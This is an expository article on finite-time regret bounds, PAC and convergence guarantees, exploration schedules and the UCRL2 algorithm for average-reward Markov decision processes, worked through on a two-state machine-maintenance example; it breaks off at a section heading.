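# Finite-time regret bounds and convergence rates in ergodic Markov decision processes, and what they say about safety and performance in practice

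## Markov decision processes, average reward and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns by acting. The learner takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and acts again. With experience, it should choose actions that bring more reward. The standard mathematical model of the learner's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers also use to model queues, inventories and machine maintenance.

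A learner that starts out ignorant has to try things, and some of them will turn out badly. A convergence result guarantees that the learner's behaviour approaches the best possible given unlimited time, but it allows any amount of damage along the way. A regret bound limits how far the learner's total reward can fall short of the best possible after any finite number of steps T. Regret bounds are therefore more useful to someone worried about what a learning system does before it is competent. How much reassurance they offer depends on how the theorems define loss and the class of environments they cover.

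### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. At each step the learner sees the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a random reward with mean r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. By convention, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), who introduced the UCRL2 algorithm in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards from any other bounded interval can be rescaled, and that the regret bounds in that paper then grow in proportion to the interval's width.

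A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and it is stationary if it does not change over time. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) defines a learner more generally, as a map from the whole history of states, actions and rewards to probabilities over the next action. The learner knows which states and actions exist, but not the transition probabilities and usually not the mean rewards.

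A small example is a workshop machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it carefully or fast. Once it is broken, the operator can only attempt a repair.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of a change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | careful | 0.6 | 0.01 (breaks) |
| working | fast | 0.9 | 0.1 (breaks) |
| broken | repair | 0 | 0.1 (works again) |

Problems of this kind are common in the field. For instance, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares learning algorithms on a four-state maintenance problem from Hillier and Lieberman. Two states are enough to show everything in this section, and they keep the arithmetic short.

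### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. For the machine, it depends on the share of time x that the machine spends working. In the long run, breakdowns and successful repairs must balance. If the operator is always careful, then 0.01x = 0.1(1 − x), so x = 10/11 and the gain is 0.6 × 10/11 = 0.545. If the operator always runs the machine fast, then 0.1x = 0.1(1 − x), so x = 1/2 and the gain is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The careful policy is optimal, with gain g* = 0.545, although running fast gives a 50% higher reward on every working step.

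The gain does not depend on the starting state, but starting with a broken machine does affect the total reward. The bias h(s) of a policy measures this effect by summing the expected reward minus the gain over all future steps, starting from state s. If the sum keeps oscillating, Boone and Maillard take the limit of its running averages. Under the careful policy, the bias is 0.496 for a working machine and −4.959 for a broken one.

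Nobody has to compute that infinite sum directly, because gain and bias solve a small system of linear equations, the Poisson equation. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, give it in the form

g + h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

where a is the action that the policy picks in s and the sum runs over all next states s′. The right-hand side is the reward of this step plus the bias of wherever the process lands. The left-hand side is the bias of the present state plus the g that an average step brings in anyway. For the broken machine the equation reads g + h(broken) = 0.1 h(working) + 0.9 h(broken), which rearranges to h(working) − h(broken) = g / 0.1 = 5.45. The equation for the working machine confirms the gain: 0.6 − 0.01 × 5.45 = 0.545.

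That difference, the largest bias minus the smallest, is the bias span. Here it is the expected reward lost to a single breakdown, 5.45, because a repair takes ten steps on average and each step loses 0.545. The equations fix the bias only up to an additive constant, so only differences in bias matter.

For the optimal gain and bias, the same equation holds with the best available action on the right-hand side, and it then goes by the name of the Bellman optimality equation:

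g* + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }.

From here on, h without further comment means the optimal bias.

### Bellman gaps and regret

An action that does not attain the maximum falls short of it by some amount. This is the Bellman gap,

Δ(s, a) = g* + h(s) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

the expected total reward lost by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally ever after. It is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal action. On the machine, one fast step has a gap of 0.545 + 0.1 × 5.45 − 0.9 = 0.191. The same number comes out of a more homely calculation. Going fast instead of careful brings in 0.3 more at once and raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.09; a breakdown costs 5.45, so the extra risk costs 0.491, and 0.491 − 0.3 = 0.191.

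Regret is the total shortfall of a learner after T steps, measured against T times the optimal gain:

regret after T steps = T g* − (reward collected in T steps).

The benchmark T g* only approximates the maximum expected reward over T steps, which also depends on the starting state and on which actions are best just before the end. According to Jaksch and colleagues, the difference does not grow with T.

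Regret and Bellman gaps are nearly the same thing, and the reason takes two lines. Rearranging the definition of the gap, the expected shortfall in step t is g* − r(s_t, a_t) = Δ(s_t, a_t) + E[h(s_{t+1})] − h(s_t), where the expectation is over the next state. Add this up over T steps. Each bias appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first and the last, and what remains is

expected regret = expected sum of Bellman gaps + E[h(last state)] − h(first state),

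where the last state is the one in which the process stands after step T. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, derive the identity in this form. The order of the two bias terms is easy to get wrong, and Boone and Zhang print them the other way round. One careful step on a working machine settles the matter. Its gap is zero and its expected regret is 0.545 − 0.6, about −0.055. The expected change in bias is 0.01 × (−5.45), which is also about −0.055. Nothing in the theory hangs on the slip, since the bias difference can never exceed the span in either direction. That is how Boone and Maillard put it: expected regret equals the expected sum of gaps to within the bias span, for any learner and any T.

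For the machine, only fast has a positive gap, so a learner's expected regret is 0.191 times the expected number of fast steps, to within 5.45. An operator who always goes fast finds the machine working half the time and so loses about 0.095 a step, which is the difference between the gains of 0.545 and 0.45. Because of the boundary term, an operator who always acts optimally but starts with a broken machine ends up with an expected regret of almost 5. No learner can push its expected regret below −5.45.

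In a single run, though, the result can be anything from a large gain to a large loss, and realised regret can be negative, as Shihab and colleagues note. Suppose the operator runs a working machine fast ten times in a row. With probability 0.39, it is still working at the tenth step. In that case the ten steps have earned 9 against a benchmark of 5.45, so regret is −3.55, even though the Bellman gaps of the operator's decisions add up to 1.91. Boone and Maillard prefer to work with this sum of gaps, a form of pseudo-regret, because it excludes luck that no learner can control. A bound on expected regret guarantees the quality of decisions averaged over many hypothetical runs. Some theorems instead bound the realised regret of one run with high probability, so it is worth checking which kind of bound a theorem gives.

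### How the states hang together

Whether a learner can recover from a mistake depends on which states lead to which, and the theory sorts MDPs accordingly.

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Its diameter D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each trip. On the machine, the quickest way from working to broken is to go fast, which takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average. A repair also takes 10 steps on average, so D = 10. The diameter includes trips to undesirable states, such as broken. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite, and its optimal gain is then the same from every starting state.

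Jaksch and colleagues, who introduced the diameter D, argue that a finite D seems necessary for any interesting regret bound. A learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to get out. In the simpler bandit problem, there is only one state, so a poor action affects only the reward for that step.

The bias span is never larger than the diameter, D, a result that *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces to the work of Jaksch and of Bartlett and Tewari. From the worst state, a learner could reach the best one in at most D steps on average and then behave optimally. Rewards are never negative, so each step of the trip falls at most g* short of the optimal average reward. The two biases therefore differ by at most g* × D, which is at most D. In the machine example, the span is exactly g* × D because repairs earn no reward.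 The span can also be much smaller, and it would be zero if every action earned a reward of 0.6, however long the repairs took.

Weakly communicating MDPs are a slightly larger class, which also allows states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. The remaining states can all be reached from one another. An example is a machine with a third state, "new", which it leaves at the first step and never re-enters. Its diameter is infinite because no other state leads back to "new", but the optimal gain is unaffected. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, credit Bartlett and Tewari with showing that low regret requires at least this condition. Environments that fail it have traps, where one wrong step can put good reward permanently out of reach.

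Ergodicity is a much stronger condition than either. Wei and colleagues define an MDP as ergodic if the Markov chain under every stationary policy is irreducible and aperiodic, meaning that it keeps visiting every state, without a fixed period. The machine example is ergodic because even the careful operator sometimes breaks the machine, every breakdown eventually ends, and the machine can stay in the same state from one step to the next, which rules out a fixed period. If the probability of a breakdown under careful operation were zero, the MDP would still be communicating and its diameter would still be 10, but it would no longer be ergodic, because an operator who is always careful would never see a breakdown.

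In an ergodic MDP, the learner gathers information about every state even if it doesn't deliberately explore, and Wei and colleagues call such environments arguably easier to learn for that reason. But ergodicity also means that no stationary policy can avoid a bad state forever, so a policy can at most make visits to it rare.

Two more quantities describe how quickly this happens, and both depend on the policy. Wei and colleagues define the mixing time as the number of steps until the distribution over states is close to its long-run value, from any starting state and under the policy that converges most slowly. Close means the absolute differences in probability add up to at most 1/4. For the machine, the careful policy converges most slowly, and the mixing time is 18 steps. If the machine always went fast, it would take 7 steps.

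The hitting time concerns how long a policy takes to reach a given state, but definitions differ enough to cause confusion. Wei and colleagues define it as one divided by the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. The careful operator's machine is broken 1/11 of the time, so the value is 11. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the longest expected travel time between two states under one given policy. For the careful policy, that is the trip from working to broken, which takes 100 steps on average. The value of 11 is smaller because it is the expected time from one broken step to the next, and most of those intervals are very short because repairs usually fail. By contrast, the diameter of 10 is based on the fastest policy for each trip and depends only on the transition probabilities.

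### What "ergodic" means, and to whom

"Ergodic" has a second meaning, which is common in work on safety. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state is reachable from any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, they write, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This is the communicating property defined above. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* likewise calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, and notes that other work often requires this of every policy.

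The two usages differ in whether some policy or every policy must reach all states. According to Boone and Maillard, an MDP is communicating exactly when every policy that gives each action a positive probability keeps returning to each state. A learner that keeps trying every action will therefore reach every state in a communicating MDP. In an ergodic MDP, any policy will do so, even one that always takes the same action in a given state.

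The difference matters when one applies a theorem from one literature in the other. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most exploration guarantees assume ergodicity and that most physical systems violate it, giving the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. They mean the weaker property, and a system that lacks it also lacks the stronger one. But a system can have the weaker property without the stronger one. The machine with a perfectly safe careful mode is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, since every mistake is repairable, but theorems that need strict ergodicity do not apply to it. From here on, "ergodic" has the strict sense, and "communicating" refers to Moldovan and Abbeel's weaker property.

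*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a slightly different textbook definition, which requires a single recurrent class (one set of states that the process keeps revisiting) under every deterministic stationary policy and leaves out the condition on periods. The paper itself is about ergodic rewards. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average along one long run. These averages can differ greatly. In the paper's example, a player bets all their wealth on a fair coin toss each round and either gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent. Average wealth over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but almost every individual player eventually loses almost everything.

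In a strictly ergodic MDP, the average reward across many runs and the average over time in a single run converge to the same value. Baumann and colleagues prove this for any starting state, provided the chain under the policy has one recurrent class and no fixed period. The gain of 0.545 is therefore both the average reward per step across a thousand careful workshops and what any one of them earns per step if it stays open long enough.

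### Why average reward, and why without resets

Average reward is one way to score behaviour over time, though not the most common in practice. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes episodic tasks, which end and restart, from continual tasks, which may go on forever and are scored by average reward instead of total reward. Shihab and colleagues give recommendation, queueing control and inventory management as examples of continual tasks. A popular alternative to average reward is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, for some factor γ below one.

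*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) criticizes discounting for putting short-term above long-run performance and for making the solution depend on the starting state. The machine illustrates the first effect. With γ below about 0.935, fast becomes the better action on a working machine, because the losses from a breakdown come too late to outweigh 0.3 now. Choosing γ = 0.9 would give a policy that earns 0.45 per step instead of 0.545. The problem disappears if γ is close enough to one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) relies on this when it applies well-known discounted algorithms to tasks that never end and scores them by average reward. But how close γ must be depends on the environment, which the learner does not know.

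The choice also affects which failures count as regret. Jaksch and colleagues contrast their definition with one by Strehl and Littman, who use discounted reward and compare the learner with an optimal policy along the learner's own path. With γ = 0, any policy that takes the largest immediate reward has no regret under Strehl and Littman's definition, even if it never reaches the states with good rewards. In the machine example, an operator who always goes fast would have no regret by that definition, but loses 0.095 a step indefinitely when measured against T g*.

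Much other work on reinforcement learning evaluates only the final policy. Jaksch and colleagues evaluate the learner while it learns, so the absence of resets is essential. Suppose someone repaired the machine for free every seven steps. Going fast at every step would then be the best policy, since most of the loss from a breakdown would not count against the learner. Without these resets, the learner has to repair what it breaks, and the lost production adds to its regret.

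Resets also seem to make learning itself easier. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that removing resets hurts the performance of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and reduces the variety of states it visits. An algorithm that performs well with regular resets may therefore perform much worse in a plant that runs without them.

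## What convergence to an optimal policy leaves unsaid

Even a learner that is affected by its own breakdowns can be proven to eventually act optimally. Such proofs establish several different results, which are easy to confuse because they all describe a learner that improves.

The classical guarantee is that, with probability 1, the learner's policy, or the table of values from which it derives a policy, converges to the optimal one. A weaker-looking guarantee is that the average reward per step tends to g*, which is the same as regret growing more slowly than T. Both describe behavior in the limit. A PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee gives a finite bound on the number of steps on which the learner acts more than ε worse than optimally. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and can be computed beforehand from ε, δ and the size of the environment. A regret bound valid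 at every T is also finite, but it limits the total loss instead of the number of bad steps.

### Which guarantee implies which

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, worked out most of the relations for episodic tasks, measuring how far each episode's policy falls short of the best one. They caution that the relations do not directly apply to learning that never restarts. However, the counterexamples are simple enough to rebuild on the machine by replacing an episode's shortfall with an action's Bellman gap.

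If behaviour converges to an optimal policy, the average reward tends to the optimum, at least in a communicating MDP. The expected Bellman gaps tend to zero, so their running average does too, and regret differs from their sum by at most the bias span. The implication fails when there are traps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that their limit definitions count an agent as optimal even after it has entered a "hell" it cannot leave.

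The behaviour has to converge, not just the estimates. If an operator tosses a coin on every working step, forever, to decide between careful and fast, a learning algorithm can find the correct values from the unlimited data on both actions. But the workshop still earns 0.484 a step instead of 0.545.

Convergence alone implies neither a PAC bound nor a regret bound. An operator who goes fast for the first N steps and is careful afterwards converges to the optimal policy, whatever N is. If N is a billion, the operator forgoes about 95 million in reward.

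A regret bound does not imply convergence either. Suppose an operator is always careful, except that at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on it runs the machine fast if the machine is working. A million steps include 20 of these, which together add at most 3.8 to the regret. Expected regret stays below a multiple of log T at every T, yet the operator repeats the same mistake infinitely often and never settles on a policy. Dann and colleagues show that the same can be done with any regret bound that grows without limit, by letting the learner make another mistake whenever the bound has grown enough to allow it. They add that regret does not distinguish a few severe errors from many small ones. In their example of drug treatment, a learner with an optimal regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

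PAC guarantees fail differently, because they don't count a step as bad if its gap is within the tolerance ε. If ε is 0.2, an operator who always goes fast never takes a bad step, since the gap of a fast step is 0.191, but still loses 0.095 a step forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they have found a policy within the tolerance, so this kind of permanent loss can occur in practice.

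Someone who knows T in advance can choose the tolerance ε accordingly, but the resulting regret bound is poor. With about 1/ε² bad steps and a loss of up to ε on each of the others, regret is of order 1/ε² + εT. The best choice of ε is about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, that is 10,000 at a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √T. Jaksch and colleagues find that T^(2/3) is also the best regret obtainable from the bounds for E3 and R-Max, two early PAC algorithms. Both need a mixing time as input. A learner that doesn't know the mixing time can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it has no rule for when to stop, and the bounds then become exponential in the true mixing time.

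In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) prefers PAC guarantees to regret where mistakes have serious consequences, because regret is an average-case measure. One example is a clinical trial, where it would be unacceptable to make thousands of harmful assignments while an algorithm converges. But Steier's definition only requires a PAC learner to produce a good policy after a specified number of episodes, and it doesn't limit the harm to patients before then. It is therefore better suited to deciding which treatment to adopt than to deciding how to run the trial.

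A bound that holds with high probability can also fail to limit expected regret. Suppose that in one workshop out of twenty the operator always goes fast and never improves, while the operators in the others are always careful. A bound on the sum of Bellman gaps that holds with probability 95% can then be as small as zero, even though expected regret grows by about 4,800 every million steps.

### Why the learner has to keep trying harmful actions

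Q-learning, the best-known algorithm with a convergence proof, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. This fraction is called the step size. All other entries stay the same.

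The proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often because each observed transition is a noisy sample, and only unlimited averaging removes the noise. If the learner gives up on an action after ten tries, any error left in its estimate is permanent. Kearns and Singh observed in 1998 that the classical proofs assume that the data come from an arbitrary exploration policy and then prove convergence. Whoever uses the algorithm must ensure that this policy tries everything often enough, and must bear any losses that result.

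A common way to do this is to explore at random with a probability that falls over time. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) studies learners of this kind. Suppose the operator explores at step t with probability ε_t, choosing one of the two actions at random, and otherwise takes the action that looks better. How fast may ε_t fall?

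By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. This follows because the probability of at least one more event after step n is no larger than the expected number of such events, which is the remaining tail of the sum and shrinks to zero as n grows.

If ε_t = 1/t², the sum is 1.64, so the operator explores fewer than two times on average over an infinite run. On a second machine, where a fast step causes a breakdown with probability 0.02 instead of 0.1, always going fast is the better policy, with a gain of 0.75. With this schedule, an operator who starts out believing that fast is worse has at least a 36% chance of never trying it, and would then lose 0.205 per step forever.

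If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, the converse half of the lemma implies that infinitely many of them occur. Schedules such as 1/t, 1/√t and 1/ln t therefore keep exploring forever on the machine, where every policy keeps returning to the working state. They may fail in an MDP that is only communicating, because some state might be reachable only by two exploratory steps in a row. Under the 1/t schedule, the probability of two such steps is of order 1/t², which has a finite sum, so visits to that state eventually stop. The 1/√t schedule still produces infinitely many visits when two steps in a row are needed, but not when three are. A schedule that depends on the number of visits to the current state, instead of on the total number of steps, avoids this problem.

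A better algorithm cannot avoid the requirement itself. Dann and colleagues prove that no learner can have both an expected regret that grows more slowly than T in every environment and a finite PAC bound at small tolerances. Their proof uses two bandits that are hard to tell apart, and it would also work with the two machines.

Suppose a learner on the original machine has some probability β of ever going fast at most N times. On the second machine, each fast step is a fifth as likely to cause a breakdown and slightly more likely not to, so any history with at most N fast steps is at least 0.2^N times as likely as on the original. The learner therefore has a probability of at least 0.2^N × β of abandoning fast, even though it is the better action on the second machine, and losing 0.205 a step from then on. This probability may be tiny, but it does not depend on T, so expected regret grows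 in proportion to T.

A learner with low expected regret on both machines must therefore go fast infinitely often on the machine where going fast is harmful. For learners that do well everywhere, the number of tries must grow at least on the order of log T. According to Dann and colleagues, UCRL2 tries every action in every state infinitely often because its margins of error contain a factor that grows with log T.

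A learner can stop exploring for good only by accepting a permanent risk of having settled on the wrong action. Dann and colleagues define a guarantee that allows this risk, called Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes that fall short of optimal by more than ε stays below a bound for every ε at the same time. With that probability, the learner also converges to an optimal policy, satisfies an ordinary PAC bound for every ε, and has regret of order √T. The guarantee does not cover the remaining runs. Their algorithm UBEV achieves Uniform-PAC with margins of error of order √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action, so a margin does not widen while its action goes untried.

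A Uniform-PAC learner may still play a very bad policy at some large but finite time, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. They instead require the shortfall in each round t to stay below a decreasing function of t, which can shrink no faster than about 1/√t. Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data indicate that it is suboptimal can reach this rate in bandits, and Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for episodic MDPs. They prove that the rate is out of reach for optimistic algorithms, a family that includes UCRL2 and acts as if the most rewarding environment compatible with the data were the true one.

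### Two schedules that both converge

The reward lost and the breakdowns added by infinite exploration depend on the schedule. Suppose two operators already prefer the careful action, and one explores with probability 1/√t while the other explores with probability 1/ln t (or with certainty at the start, where the formula exceeds one). Half of the exploratory steps are fast. Each fast step reduces reward by 0.191 and adds 0.09 to the expected number of breakdowns. The totals below treat every step as if it were taken in the working state.

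| Steps | Reward lost, 1/√t | Reward lost, 1/ln t | Extra breakdowns, 1/√t | Extra breakdowns, 1/ln t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 | 120 | 9 | 56 |
| 1 million | 190 | 7,500 | 90 | 3,500 |
| 100 million | 1,900 | 550,000 | 900 | 260,000 |

The true figures are 10% to 20% lower because an operator cannot run a broken machine fast. Under either schedule, the operator tries both actions infinitely often, the policy converges to the careful one, and the average reward tends to 0.545. But the chance of exploring falls to 1% after 10,000 steps under the first schedule and after about 10^43 steps under the second.

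The reward column also understates the harm. Over one million steps, the 1/ln t schedule loses about 1.4% of the optimal reward. Careful operation causes about 10,000 breakdowns over the same period, and exploration increases that number by 35%.

These totals leave out any loss from misjudging which action is better, and cutting exploration makes such mistakes more likely. A 1/t schedule also has an infinite sum, and its exploration adds almost no loss. But an operator who prefers the careful action would choose the fast one only about seven times in the first million steps, which is far too few to tell whether it breaks the machine one time in ten or one time in fifty.

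### Step sizes and hidden constants

Even with unlimited data on every action, the speed of convergence can vary enormously with the step size. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) compares two choices of step size, and Q-learning converges under both. If the step size at time t is 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the time to convergence is polynomial in the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter under discounting. If the step size is 1/t, the time is exponential in the horizon, and a simple example in the paper proves that better analysis could not remove the exponential.

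Convergence can be very slow even in a problem with one state, one action and a constant reward of 1. The correct value is 1/(1 − γ), and an update with step size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and a step size of 1/t, the error shrinks like t^(−0.01), so halving it takes nearly 10^30 updates. A step size of 1/t^0.6 needs about 4,300, and 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), a linear schedule rescaled by the horizon, needs 100. Noisy problems take longer, but *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (Wainwright, 2019) derives finite-time bounds for both the polynomial and the rescaled linear schedule. Discounting approximates average reward only when γ is close to one, where the plain 1/t schedule performs worst.

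How to choose the step size is still an open question. In *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu write that constant step sizes leave a persistent bias and that polynomially decaying ones are prohibitively slow. They analyse a step size that decreases linearly to zero over a run of known length.

A regret bound that holds only in the limit can also be uninformative for a long time. Burnetas and Katehakis in 1997, and Tewari and Bartlett in 2008, proved that regret in ergodic MDPs can grow as slowly as log T. Jaksch and colleagues remark that these asymptotic bounds leave out an additive term that is exponential in the number of states. If that term were 2^S for an MDP with S = 30 states, it would exceed a billion, whereas the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. Regret can never exceed T, so such a bound would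 be uninformative for the first billion steps. The logarithmic bound that Jaksch and colleagues prove for UCRL2 holds at every T and requires only a finite diameter.

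## How the UCRL2 algorithm works

The exploration schedules in the last section fix in advance how often a learner tries an action that looks bad. At certain steps, UCRL2 (upper confidence reinforcement learning) instead uses the data to calculate how high each policy's gain could still be, and then follows the policy with the highest possible gain. An action with poor results from a few tries may still have a high upper bound, so the learner tries it again. After many tries the bound is lower, and the learner chooses other actions.

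### The algorithms that led to it

The idea behind UCRL2 goes back to the index policies that Burnetas and Katehakis published in 1997. An index policy scores each action in the current state by the best return compatible with a confidence region around the estimates, then picks the action with the highest score. Auer writes in *Online regret in reinforcement learning* that the logarithmic regret bound for these policies takes effect only after A^S steps, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states.

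In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) avoided the exponential with E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). In an unfamiliar state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state counts as known. When E3 reaches a known state, it makes two plans on a partial model, which contains the known states and one extra state that stands for all the others. One plan maximises reward among the known states, and the other maximises the chance of leaving them within T steps, where T here is a mixing time that the user supplies. If the first plan comes close to the optimal return, E3 follows it. Otherwise, it follows the second.

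One of the two plans always works. If the optimal policy earns much more than is possible in the known states, it must earn the difference in the unknown states, so some policy reaches them with a reasonable probability. The basic version of E3 also needs the optimal return as an input to make this comparison.

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced the R-Max algorithm, which needs only one plan. In its model, every action it has not tried often enough leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The best plan in this model either heads for one of these unknown actions or stays with known ones because reaching an unknown action would not increase the expected reward. Earlier algorithms had used the same optimistic bias as a heuristic, and Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it formally.

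The weak point of R-Max is its abrupt switch from treating an action as unknown to treating it as known. Until the switch, the algorithm assumes that the action is perfect. Afterwards it treats its estimates as exact, so they have to be very good by then. The proof requires about (4ST/ε)³ tries of each action when rewards lie between 0 and 1. T is again a mixing time, but here it means the number of steps until a policy's expected average reward is within ε of its gain. On the machine, an ε of 0.04 is small enough to distinguish careful from fast, and the careful policy then has a T of 124, so the threshold is about 15 trillion tries of each action.

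In place of the threshold, Auer and Ortner, in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*, used confidence intervals that narrow gradually. Their algorithm, UCRL, needs no mixing time as input, and its regret bound is logarithmic at every T. But they assumed that every policy can reach every state from every other, which is ergodicity without the condition on periods. (They call such MDPs unichain, a word that Kearns and Singh use for something weaker.)

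UCRL searched only among MDPs that satisfy this assumption, and the proof relied on a theorem about how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. That theorem does not hold for communicating MDPs in general. Auer and Ortner conjectured that a slightly modified algorithm would still have logarithmic regret in these MDPs, but said that a proof would need a different analysis.

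Jaksch and colleagues introduced UCRL2 with an analysis that replaced the ergodicity assumption with a finite diameter. The algorithm does not need the diameter as an input, because the diameter appears only in the regret theorem. Its inputs are the sets of states and actions and a confidence parameter δ, the probability of failure that the user accepts for the regret bound.

### One episode

UCRL2 divides time into episodes of varying length and follows a single stationary policy in each. At step t, when an episode begins, it has a count N(s, a) of how often it has taken each action in each state. It also has the average reward r̂(s, a) from those tries and the fraction p̂(s′ | s, a) of them that led to each next state s′. From these it builds a set of plausible MDPs. An MDP belongs to the set if its mean rewards r̃, which must lie between 0 and 1, and its transition probabilities p̃ satisfy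 two conditions for every state and action:

|r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ √( 7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2 max{1, N(s, a)}) ),

Σ |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / max{1, N(s, a)} ).

The sum runs over all next states, and the right-hand sides are the two confidence radii. Both radii shrink like one over the square root of the number of tries, but they also grow slowly with t, so the calculated uncertainty about an action rises slightly while the learner neglects it.

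The constants in the second radius come from an inequality of Weissman and colleagues. After n tries, the total difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities is at least ε with probability at most (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2). Jaksch and colleagues set this probability to at most δ/(20SAt⁷) and solve for ε. Taking the logarithm turns t⁷ into 7 log t, the 2 in the exponent doubles the 7 to 14, and 2^S produces the factor S. The power of t is this high because the guarantee must cover every possible count n and every step t. The true MDP falls outside the set at step t with probability below δ/(15t⁶), and these probabilities sum to less than δ/14 over all steps.

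Next, the algorithm looks for the policy and the plausible MDP that together give the highest gain. It follows this policy until it reaches a state where it has already taken the prescribed action as often during the current episode as in all earlier episodes combined. Then it updates the estimates and starts a new episode.

### Extended value iteration

The set contains infinitely many MDPs, but finding the best policy over all of them takes only a small change to a standard method. For a single known MDP, value iteration starts from u₀(s) = 0 and repeats

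u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) u_i(s′) }.

The value u_i(s) is the largest expected total reward achievable in i steps starting from state s. After enough rounds, each further round adds about g* to every value.

Extended value iteration uses the highest plausible reward and adds a second maximum, over the plausible transition probabilities:

u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of { r̃(s, a) + max over p̃ of Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) u_i(s′) }.

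Boone and Zhang describe this as ordinary value iteration on a larger MDP, in which each action combines a real action, a plausible reward and a plausible transition law. In effect, the planner chooses the most favorable rewards and transition laws that the data allow.

Jaksch and colleagues compute the inner maximum with a simple procedure from Strehl and Littman. It sorts the states by their current value u_i and raises the probability of the highest-valued state by half the radius, up to a maximum of 1. It then removes the surplus, first from the lowest-valued state, then from the next lowest, until the probabilities add up to 1 again. The increase is half the radius because the radius limits the total change, including both the probability added and the probability removed. Suppose the estimated probabilities of three states, from best to worst, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the radius is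 0.8. The best state's probability rises to 0.6, the worst state's falls to 0, and the middle state's falls to 0.4.

This takes on the order of S operations for each state and action, so one round of extended value iteration takes on the order of S²A operations. The rounds stop when the increments u_{i+1}(s) − u_i(s) for all states are within 1/√t of one another, where t is the step at which the episode began. The resulting policy has a gain within 1/√t of the highest in the set.

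Extended value iteration converges whenever the set of plausible MDPs contains at least one communicating MDP. Ordinary value iteration on a single MDP can oscillate forever if the process cycles through the states with a fixed period. The extended version avoids this because it always chooses transitions with a positive probability of moving to the highest-valued state, even from that state itself.

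### The machine at step 1,000

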